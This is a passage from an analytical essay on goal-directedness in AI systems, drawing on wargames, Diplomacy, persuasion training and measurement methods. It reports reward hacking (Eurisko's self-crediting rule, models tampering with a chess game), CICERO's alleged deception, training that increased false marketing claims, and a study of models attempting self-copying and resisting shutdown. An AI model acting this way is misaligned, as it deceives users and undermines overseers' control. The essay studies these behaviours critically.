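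The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet, mostly of fast ships without armour. This fleet reportedly gained from destroying its own ships. In a companion paper, Lenat writes that the new rules created further loopholes, one of which involved a ship that, when damaged, fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility. This would help if, for example, the rules set a fleet's agility to that of its least agile ship. With nine ships at agility 6 and one damaged ship at 1, sinking the damaged ship would raise the fleet's agility from 1 to 6.

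That account is a single sentence from Lenat, who entered the fleet. He later credited Eurisko with the idea, but doesn't specify in the paper how many ships sank themselves or whether any did so during the tournament. Scuttling can't have directly decided the 1982 final, because the opponent resigned without firing a shot. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on a forum for players of the game, Pete reports looking for the list of ships in the 1982 fleet without finding it. Another player there objects that the published rules contained nothing about scuttling ships, so a referee must have allowed it or the tournament must have had its own rules. The story is probably true as a description of the design, but there is no good evidence that scuttling won any battles.

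Many of Eurisko's other discoveries weren't destructive. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat describes such finds as loopholes in the game rather than insights into naval warfare. He suggests that Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, since most human designers applied rules that hold in real life.

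Eurisko therefore supports the narrow version of the theory. Its search favoured whatever won simulated battles, including sacrifice when sacrifice carried no penalty. But Lenat also guided the search. He reviewed the results about every 12 hours of computing time, removed bad rules and rewarded promising ones, and he gave Eurisko only 40 per cent of the credit for the win.

Eurisko scored the worth of each of its rules and recorded which rule had created each new concept. Johnson describes a rule that exploited a loophole in this system. It did nothing useful, but its worth kept rising because it searched for the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Language models have taken similar shortcuts. Some that were told to beat a much stronger chess program have tampered with the game instead of playing better moves.

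### Diplomacy with and without a pull towards human play

Eurisko needed no allies, because each battle was between two fleets. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. No player starts out strong enough to win alone, so each depends on others to make moves in its support, and an aggressive player who makes enemies of all six others usually loses.

In chess or Go, a program that has become unbeatable against copies of itself will also beat people, but in Diplomacy the copies can settle on conventions about whom to support and when to attack that no human player shares. In 2021, a team at Meta trained a Diplomacy program called DORA from scratch by having it play against itself. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

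Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore combined self-play with imitation. Their program played no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages. It learned to seek a high score while staying close to a model of human play, the same kind of trade-off as in piKL, described earlier. The training produced a better model of how people play and a player that responds well to that model.

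Two versions of the program competed with 62 people, from beginners to experts, over 200 games. Both had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on an Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. In this game, imitating people helped the program win. But Diplomacy doesn't score harm separately, so we can't tell from these results whether imitating people also made the program less treacherous.

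CICERO, which Meta's Diplomacy team described in *Science* in 2022, played the version of Diplomacy in which players exchange messages. A planning program predicted what the other players would do, partly from the conversation so far, and chose moves that would score well without departing too far from human play. A language model trained on messages from human games then wrote to the other players, guided by the moves the plan called for from both CICERO and the recipient. Other programs removed messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much.

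In 40 anonymous online games, CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Its designers had tried to make it largely honest by training the language model on messages that matched what the sender went on to do. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that it deceived people anyway. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England, then assured England of its support.

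CICERO's design could explain its broken promises without any intention to deceive. The language model described CICERO's current plan, but the planner made a new one before each move, and nothing required the new plan to keep earlier promises. A promise could therefore match the plan when CICERO sent it but no longer match it one turn later. This explains broken agreements better than it explains the message to England, which CICERO sent after planning to attack. The other player is betrayed in either case, and the betrayal raises CICERO's score whenever it gains territory.

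### Points, customers and votes

Betrayal is part of the game in Diplomacy, so researchers have to measure reward and harm separately to find out whether training for one increases the other. Pan, Chan and colleagues did this in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from 134 text adventures in which the player chooses how the story continues. The games awarded points for achievements, while labels on the scenes recorded conduct such as deception, injury and the pursuit of power. They tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to collect points, and agents based on language models that are now several generations old.

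The researchers found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, but agents could do reasonably well at both when steered away from harm. The tension partly reflects how the stories award points. If a writer gives points for seizing the throne, an agent trained on those points will learn that ruthlessness is rewarded, though another story could reward mercy.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, votes and attention. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the winning message and the reasoning that had preceded it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought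 of the messages.

El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 items for each task and tested them on another 1,024. They used GPT-4o to check the new messages for harmful content. The table compares each model before and after training with text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the audience chose the trained version's messages as often as the untrained version's.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
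|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. Populist language in campaign messages rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. Messages encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent for Qwen and from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent for Llama.

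El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off between performance and honesty look more consistent than it was, because two of its three comparisons combine results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

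A large percentage increase can also reflect a small number of cases. If each model wrote one message per test item, Qwen's false sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. Most of the other changes are too small to be convincing individually, though nearly all are in the same direction.

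In two cases, changes in the models' success also did not match changes in their false claims. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on its winning sales pitches, its win rate barely moved, at 50.1 per cent, but misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. If the models were winning over audiences with false claims, the two should have risen and fallen together. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between them in eight of ten comparisons, but each comparison has only one untrained model and two trained ones, so a correlation means little.

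El and Zou tested one case with people, and the gain in persuasion carried over. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent. These choices don't show why, and livelier writing could have persuaded people even if the pitches were entirely true.

El and Zou trained their models to reproduce text that had already won over an audience, so in a sense the models were still imitating. Such a model could exaggerate because exaggeration was common in the winning text, without working out that a particular lie would help with a particular customer. A payoff test could help show whether a model was pursuing sales or repeating a habit. If the audience checked every claim and rejected any false pitch, a model pursuing sales should become more accurate as soon as it learned this, while a model with a habit of exaggerating would continue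 until someone retrained it.

The same could happen in a wargame. If a developer trained a model only on transcripts of victories, the model would learn to do whatever the winners tended to do, which under Payne's scoring rule would include launching nuclear strikes.

### Does reinforcement learning make language models more ruthless than RLHF?

RLHF rewards answers that people like, and most people dislike answers that recommend mass killing. Training a model to win rewards whatever strategy wins, so one could reasonably expect it to produce more ruthless models.

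*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li et al., 2025) found that models trained more directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, showed convergent instrumental behaviour more often than models trained mainly by RLHF. The tests gave each model a goal and looked for signs of such behaviour, including deception, resistance to being switched off and attempts to gather resources. In one case, a model with the task of making money tried to copy itself. The paper's title refers to a thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips because it was given nothing else to value.

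The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. The models came from different companies and differed in size, training text and how long they reasoned before answering. The groups also overlap, because developers of reasoning models generally train on human preferences too. A more capable model might write a more detailed plan for any goal, including the harmful parts, whatever form of reinforcement learning it had received. A model's plan to copy itself could also come from the many stories in which machines copy themselves.

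In Rivera and colleagues' wargame, GPT-4-Base, which was trained neither on victory nor on human approval, ordered nuclear strikes more often than the four models trained with RLHF. This suggests that training on human approval can restrain a model, but it doesn't show what training on victory would do. Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game comes closer to measuring how models respond to payoffs. Only the model trained to reason moved its threshold to the right place in that game. But this is a result from one model, and the right answer harmed nobody.

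Training that makes a model a better optimiser could make it more destructive in one wargame and more peaceful in another, depending on which actions have the highest payoffs. In the earlier worked example, weakening the pull towards imitation raised the rate of nuclear strikes from 21 to 91 per cent when a strike had the highest payoff. If a strike had instead had the lowest payoff, the same change would have reduced the rate from 0.5 per cent to almost nothing.

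Penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour may also serve as a safeguard. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues on models that begin to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The penalty reduced this problem but also made the training less effective, so developers who compete on performance have an incentive to weaken it. The penalty would also preserve faults in the original model, such as GPT-4-Base's tendency to launch missiles in simulations.

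For a fair comparison, researchers could train one copy of an open model on human ratings of its moves, a second on victory in a wargame that ignores deaths, and a third on victory in the same game with a large deduction for deaths. All three would then play an unfamiliar game in which a nuclear strike guarantees defeat. If the second copy launched nuclear strikes in the training game but not in the new one, its destructiveness would be instrumental, and changing the payoffs would be enough to stop it. If it launched them in both, training to win would have left it with a habit that no longer served any objective. The third copy would show how much of the difference between the first two came from reinforcement learning on victory and how much came from a score that ignored deaths.

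## How goal-directed are language models when it is measured?

Training a model to win can change both its skill and its objective, and its number of wins reflects both. A strong player that ignores half of what it knows might still beat a weak one that applies all its skill. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 won eight of its twelve games against other models, but it was also the best at forecasting its opponents' moves, so its record doesn't show that it was more set on winning than GPT-5.2 was.

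### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score of a player that acts at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its skills. The measure is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a model that does as well as its skills allow, even if it does the task badly.

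Finding R* is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break down into smaller ones. In the simplest, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of about 10 per cent. The researchers separately asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the tower's true height. R* was the average of those tower heights.

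The following numbers are made up. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 centimetres tall on average and the tallest pair is 17. Two models each build towers that average 16.2 centimetres, but one is better at measuring.

| | Good measurer | Poor measurer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tower (R₀) | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Tower its skills allow (R*) | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm |
| Tower it builds (R) | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm |
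| Goal-directedness | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The good measurer has wasted a third of its advantage over chance.

In another task, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that any action would go wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The hardest version also withheld the heights, so the model had to measure the blocks first.

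Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough that they could be due to chance. The most common problem was that models measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

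Skill and goal-directedness did not always go together. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o carried out a given plan almost without error, yet did no better than the others when they also had to make the plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance on the two-block tower, but not to the level its skills allowed.

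A low score has other possible explanations. Long conversations can degrade a model's performance, so the researchers gave the Gemini models the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Developers also train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that objective instead of the one in the prompt, and the formula measures only pursuit of the stated goal.

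The method also can't detect imitation, because a model imitating a hasty builder would measure each block once, and so would a model only weakly directed toward building the tower. The eight models tested are several generations old. The researchers left out models in reasoning mode because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. Today's agents would need to have largely overcome this problem to do a day's work on software.

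### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a particular payoff than by assuming that it chooses at random.

The assumption has to allow for mistakes, since a clumsy player can have a goal too. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action is

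π_β(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

where u(a) is the payoff of action a and the sum runs over all the available actions. This is the earlier formula for imitation and winning, with an imitator that gives every action the same probability and with 1/λ written as β, which here stands for competence. Among all players that earn the same average payoff, this one is the most random, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

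MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a)] − log(1/n)

where n is the number of actions and E is the average over the choices the system really makes.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, or about 0.69, which predicts the mouse's 80 per cent success rate exactly. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives log ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value with two actions.

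Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the score unchanged, because β adjusts. A system that can't affect an outcome scores zero for it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the payoff. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on small programs in a grid with a cliff, not on language models. The players from the earlier worked example show how MEG would apply to a wargame in which they choose between negotiation, a conventional strike worth 1 and a nuclear strike. The table gives their MEG when the nuclear strike is always worth 2, and when it is worth 2 in half of the games and −2 in the rest. The maximum possible MEG is log 3, or about 1.10.

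| Player | Always worth 2 | Worth 2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| λ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

With fixed payoffs, the pure imitator appears far more goal-directed than the player with λ = 1, even though only the latter responds to payoffs. The imitator usually negotiates, and negotiating has the lowest payoff, so it looks as if it is trying to lose. When the payoffs vary, its choices no longer track them and its score drops to almost zero. The cheese in the mouse example changes sides for the same reason, to keep a habit from being mistaken for a goal.

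The player with λ = 1 still scores only 0.05, because the measure treats every departure from the payoffs as randomness, including a strong habit of negotiating. Replacing the random baseline with the imitator's own probabilities would give this player 0.20 and the imitator zero. That would suit wargames better, but researchers would need to know what a pure imitator would do. They could estimate this using the base model from which a chatbot was made.

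The result also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable if its "goal" is defined as taking those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They also prove that if a player's moves affect one outcome only through another, the player will seem at least as directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. For example, if moves affect victory only through territory, a player trying to win will score at least as high for territory as for victory, so MEG alone can't show which one it is pursuing.

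### Looking inside the model

A player can also fail because it is wrong about the situation. For example, a commander who bombs an empty base may be pursuing victory on bad information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by reading a model's picture of its surroundings from its internal activity.

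In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was given square grids as text and had to move to a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floor to mazes. On open floor every step was on a shortest path, but in the mazes only 67 per cent of steps were. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on habits such as preferring to move right.

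When the researchers added a key, the model sometimes went for it even when it was useless. With a locked door in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. If so, the model was both pursuing the goal in its instructions and imitating a familiar pattern, mainly where the imitation did little to hinder the goal.

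To look inside, they trained small networks called probes to work out what each square contained from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The best probe got about 70 to 75 per cent of squares right. It placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but found walls much less reliably. The researchers then asked whether each step made sense on this blurred map:

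| Grid width | Steps optimal on true grid | Steps optimal on decoded map | Wrong steps that were optimal on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Averaged over all the grids, 58 per cent of the wrong steps were right according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure overstates the evidence for this, because there are only four directions and often two of them lead towards a goal, so some wrong steps would match an inaccurate map by chance. The model's steps also fitted the true grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, which is odd if the model was acting on that map. The researchers attribute this to having reduced an uncertain position to a single square. Allowing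 several likely positions improved the fit, though a looser standard would be expected to raise it anyway.

The probe results also showed signs of planning. A probe could predict the model's next step 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy in reading the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have shifted the model's activity from the layout of the grid to the next move.

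These results do not show that the model uses the map. In a preliminary test, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. A similar study of a wargame would face the same difficulty, because a probe might find "the enemy is weak" in a model's activity before an attack even if that belief did not cause the attack.

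### Estimating preferences in the Greenland simulation

The methods so far start with a goal and ask how well the behaviour fits it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* works backwards from the behaviour to the goal. In its simulation, eight models took turns as the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game lasted five rounds, and in every round each player chose one of eight actions, such as a bilateral offer, economic pressure, military posturing or a concession. The researchers assumed that a player values an action at

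u = α·(own gain) + β·κ·(other's gain) − γ·(gap between the gains) − δ·(norm violation) − η·(broken commitment)

They set the gains for each action themselves, and marked which actions break norms. The number κ is 1 if the other player's last move was cooperative, −1 if it was escalatory and 0 otherwise. The five weights are the unknowns. (This β measures reciprocity and has nothing to do with the β in MEG.) Actions with a higher value should be more likely, according to the same exponential formula as before, and a program searches for the weights that make the model's actual choices most probable. These are four of the results, from the games in English:

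| Model | Own gain (α) | Reciprocity (β) | Dislike of inequality (γ) | Norms (δ) | Commitments (η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 | 1.23 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | 0.30 |

Taken at face value, the norm weights imply that breaking a norm makes an otherwise identical action about a hundred times less likely for Claude and about three times more likely for Kimi. Claude also escalated least, in 8.4 per cent of its moves, and Kimi most, in 31.7 per cent. But if most of the actions marked as breaking norms are escalatory, the norm weights partly measure how often each model escalated.

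The other weights fit the researchers' theory less well. The theory predicts cooperation when 3β + 4γ is greater than α. Every model met this condition, but Kimi, which met it by the widest margin, escalated the most. The researchers conclude that the condition isn't sufficient for cooperation.

These estimates are not very reliable. Kimi's 5.00 is the highest value the program allowed. When the researchers tried to recover known weights from sets of 40 artificial choices generated with them, the average error was between 56 and 106 per cent of the range tested. The real estimates use about 9,000 or more choices per model and should be more stable, but the researchers trust only the signs and the ranking of the models. Their archive also contains games that appear to come from a mock program used in place of the models. These make up most of the Danish and Chinese games, so the main results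 use only the English ones. However, by the researchers' classification, 317 of the 2,572 English games are also mock runs, and the number of choices used for the table shows that they weren't removed.

Weights that changed with the country a model played would describe the character's goals, so only weights that stayed the same across countries could reflect the model's own. The researchers also fitted each of the 48 combinations of model and role separately, and report that the signs and rankings matched the overall fits in every case they checked. This is some evidence that the weights are stable, but a weight can keep the same sign while changing greatly in size.

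The models' behaviour changed with the role. A text search found broken commitments in 36.5 per cent of Grok 4.2's moves as Greenland but about 1 per cent as the United States or NATO. Seven of the eight models had their highest rate as Greenland. These figures include the mock runs, and the number of moves in each role suggests that the models rotated in a fixed order, so a model that changed role usually faced new opponents too. Even so, a single commitment weight for Grok averages very different behaviour across roles. The researchers accept that their weights describe a model responding to a particular role prompt.

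The weights also don't carry over from one prompt to another. The models escalated far more often when the prompt primed them for coercion. When it stressed international law, they escalated about as often as under the ordinary prompt. The values attached to the actions were the same throughout, so a fixed set of weights would predict the same opening moves under all three prompts. The method will produce weights for any set of choices, including those of a mock program with no preferences. A stricter test would estimate the weights from choices made under one prompt and use them to predict choices under another.

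### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard think such difficulties are unavoidable, partly because the same behaviour can fit both broad and narrow descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, Claude's habit of threatening cities without attacking them in Payne's tournament could fit the goal "win", if threats were enough, or "win without destroying cities".

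They also object that MEG assumes a single agent in a world that doesn't react to it. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or can't smell the cheese. The best move then depends on what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a serious problem for using MEG in wargames, which consist mostly of players anticipating and reacting to each other.

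They argue that inspecting a system's internals doesn't help to measure goal-directedness, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model of the agent fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

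The best answer is that this conclusion is right but doesn't make the measurements arbitrary. An observer chooses the goal, the outcomes and the payoffs, but once those are fixed, anyone can repeat the experiment and should get the same result. The competing descriptions also lead to different predictions in some situations. If a game reached its last turn and only an attack on the enemy's cities could win it, a player that wanted only to win would attack, while one that also wanted to spare cities would not. The observer's preferences don't determine which of these happens. Experiments could also answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse, such as whether it would go for a different cheese in a different grid.

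Rajcic and Søgaard's probing result is also narrower than their conclusion. Networks with very different weights can do the same thing, so it is hard to find a goal in raw weights. Arghal and colleagues instead read a single model's activity while it worked on a task, and recovered some of what it represented. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Their objection holds against claims about how goal-directed a model is that don't specify the goal and the situations.

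### From simple tasks to crises

In Everitt and colleagues' study, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. But every task involved stacking blocks, and the researchers would want hundreds of tasks in tens of fields before relying on this finding. A simulated crisis adds opponents, moral stakes and a large literature to imitate. It also usually has no known best move, and both the grid study and the simplest version of MEG rely on having one.

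In simple strategic games, researchers can calculate the best play and compare a model's choices with it. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) put models in charge of a firm that competes with another by choosing how much to produce and invest. The rival was a program that always played its calculated equilibrium strategy. GPT-4 consistently converged on the optimum and did better than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but each model played only three times, and all three models are now very old. The rival was also so predictable that a model could reach the optimum by trial and error, and an opponent in a crisis is unlikely to be as predictable.

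*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had models play one another in a similar market and in a game about sharing network capacity. When the prompt covered several rounds and made clear that one player's gain needn't be another's loss, the models tended to maximise their combined payoff and moved away from the equilibrium. This behaviour would count as a failure if scored on self-interest, but it could equally be success at a different objective or a sensible way to earn more over many rounds.

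*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probes models' representations of an opponent's strategy and of the equilibrium in randomly generated games and a version of poker. It attributes their poor play to failures in forming beliefs from what they observe and in acting on those beliefs. A model that fails in the second way could understand a crisis correctly and still act as if it didn't, much as GPT-5.2 accurately described its losing positions in Payne's open-ended games but didn't respond to them.

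All of these studies gave the models a goal, or at least a payoff. League and Dawson's players set their own goals, and a model's skill at pursuing goals may be weak evidence of which ones it would pick. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models and 175 people choose which of six potions to learn to brew. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model varied little. If that narrowness carried over to a crisis, players free to set their own goals might settle on one early and keep it.

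A small crisis game with a known optimum would help connect the two kinds of research. The repeated game from the previous section, in which two states hold fire or raid for ten rounds, is an example. Against a retaliator, the best possible score is 32, and a random player would average 24.25. If a separate test showed that a model understood the opponent well enough to find the best plan, Everitt and colleagues' formula would give these results:

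| Behaviour | Points | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire, then raids in the last round | 32 | 1.00 |
| Always holds fire | 30 | 0.74 |
| Always raids | 14 | −1.32 |

The constant raider is the most aggressive player and does much worse than chance, so its raids can't be a competent attempt to score points. The player that never raids loses two points, perhaps because it would rather keep the peace. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on this kind of partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Developers of a model that advises on a crisis might likewise intend it to have a goal-directedness score below 1 for winning.

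## What does the distinction change in practice?

A language model advising a commander in a crisis can recommend a disastrous nuclear strike even if it is far from fully goal-directed. If the commander follows the recommendation, the same people die whether the model was pursuing victory or imitating a general. One view is therefore that the source of a move stops mattering once someone has carried it out. The opposing view is that the source still matters because it determines which remedy will work and what the model will recommend in the next crisis.

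Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a version of the first view. It finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but argues that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an AI system can affect a real war without believing it is real. In 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario mistakenly spread beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes.

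Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way. An officer then sees three reports that agree, all derived from the same invented event. The proposed safeguards include labels that stay attached to the information and exercise permissions that expire. These safeguards would help whether the third assistant was pursuing an objective or writing what usually follows a report of a missile strike.

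Such safeguards only work against errors that someone can recognise. A report is already true or false when an officer reads it, but a bad recommendation to strike may look reasonable until the enemy responds. Users therefore need some idea of what a model's advice depends on to decide how far to trust it in a crisis that nobody has rehearsed.

### One adviser, three explanations

Suppose three advisers can each recommend negotiation, a conventional strike or a nuclear strike, and each recommends the nuclear strike 91 per cent of the time. The first is a pure imitator that learned from very warlike text. The other two are versions of the earlier player with λ = 0.25, whose imitation policy gives a nuclear strike only a 5 per cent chance. Both value a nuclear strike at 2 and a conventional one at 1, but one acquired these values in training and the other takes them from the objective in its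 briefing. The table shows how often each would recommend a nuclear strike after each of two possible repairs.

| Source of the advice | Before | Imitator's nuclear strikes halved | Briefing makes a nuclear strike worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 91% | 46% | 91% |
| Trained disposition | 91% | 83% | 91% |
| Stated objective | 91% | 83% | Almost 0% |

Even a crude safeguard affects the advisers differently. If the developer blocks nuclear recommendations, the second and third advisers recommend a conventional strike 95 per cent of the time, because it is the next best way to get what they value. If the imitator's text otherwise favours negotiation over conventional strikes by 70 to 25, it recommends a conventional strike only 26 per cent of the time. Real advisers probably combine all three sources, and a real imitator would also respond to the briefing, so the differences would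 be smaller.

If the behaviour comes from the training text, the new writing on restraint that Panda and Reddie call for could take years to appear and would help only models trained afterwards. In the meantime, users could change the wording of the briefing or the language the model reasons in, which made a large difference to some of the models Touchent tested. They would gain little from asking another company's model to check the first model, since both would have learned from much the same text.

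*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this kind of dependence on shared models "algorithmic monoculture". If two advisers each give bad advice in 20 per cent of cases, both will be wrong in 4 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20 per cent if their errors coincide completely. When their errors coincide, the commander will mistake their agreement for confirmation.

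A second model is much more useful if the escalation comes from one model's trained disposition. The developer could also retrain the model to favour restraint, or the military could replace it. Jensen and colleagues note that a stable tendency should persist when researchers ask a question differently, so an adviser that escalates under many wordings and objectives may well have such a disposition. The buyer would have to repeat the tests after every update, because new training could change the disposition even if the product's name stayed the same.

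A stated objective is the easiest source to correct. If the briefing asks the adviser to settle a dispute on its country's terms, the staff can instead ask for terms that both countries could accept, and the advice should change the same day. But someone could reverse the change just as quickly. An adviser that escalates whenever its instructions make escalation worthwhile is only as cautious as the person who writes them, and that person may be frightened and short of time. The military would therefore need to control who can set the objective, as it controls who can give an order.

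The explanations also predict different behaviour in new situations. An adviser that imitates strategic writing should be most dangerous when a crisis resembles the crises in that writing, and one with a trained disposition to escalate should do so across a wider range of crises. An adviser pursuing its stated objective should escalate wherever that advances the objective, even in situations no strategist has described. It could also become more dangerous as it became more capable, because it would find more ways to advance its objective by escalating.

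The first view is right about emergency safeguards, which have to work before anyone has found the cause, but it is a poor guide to choosing or repairing an adviser. For repairs, it would be sensible to change the objective first, then the wording and then the model, going from the test that takes the least effort to the one that takes the most.

### What can games between models show?

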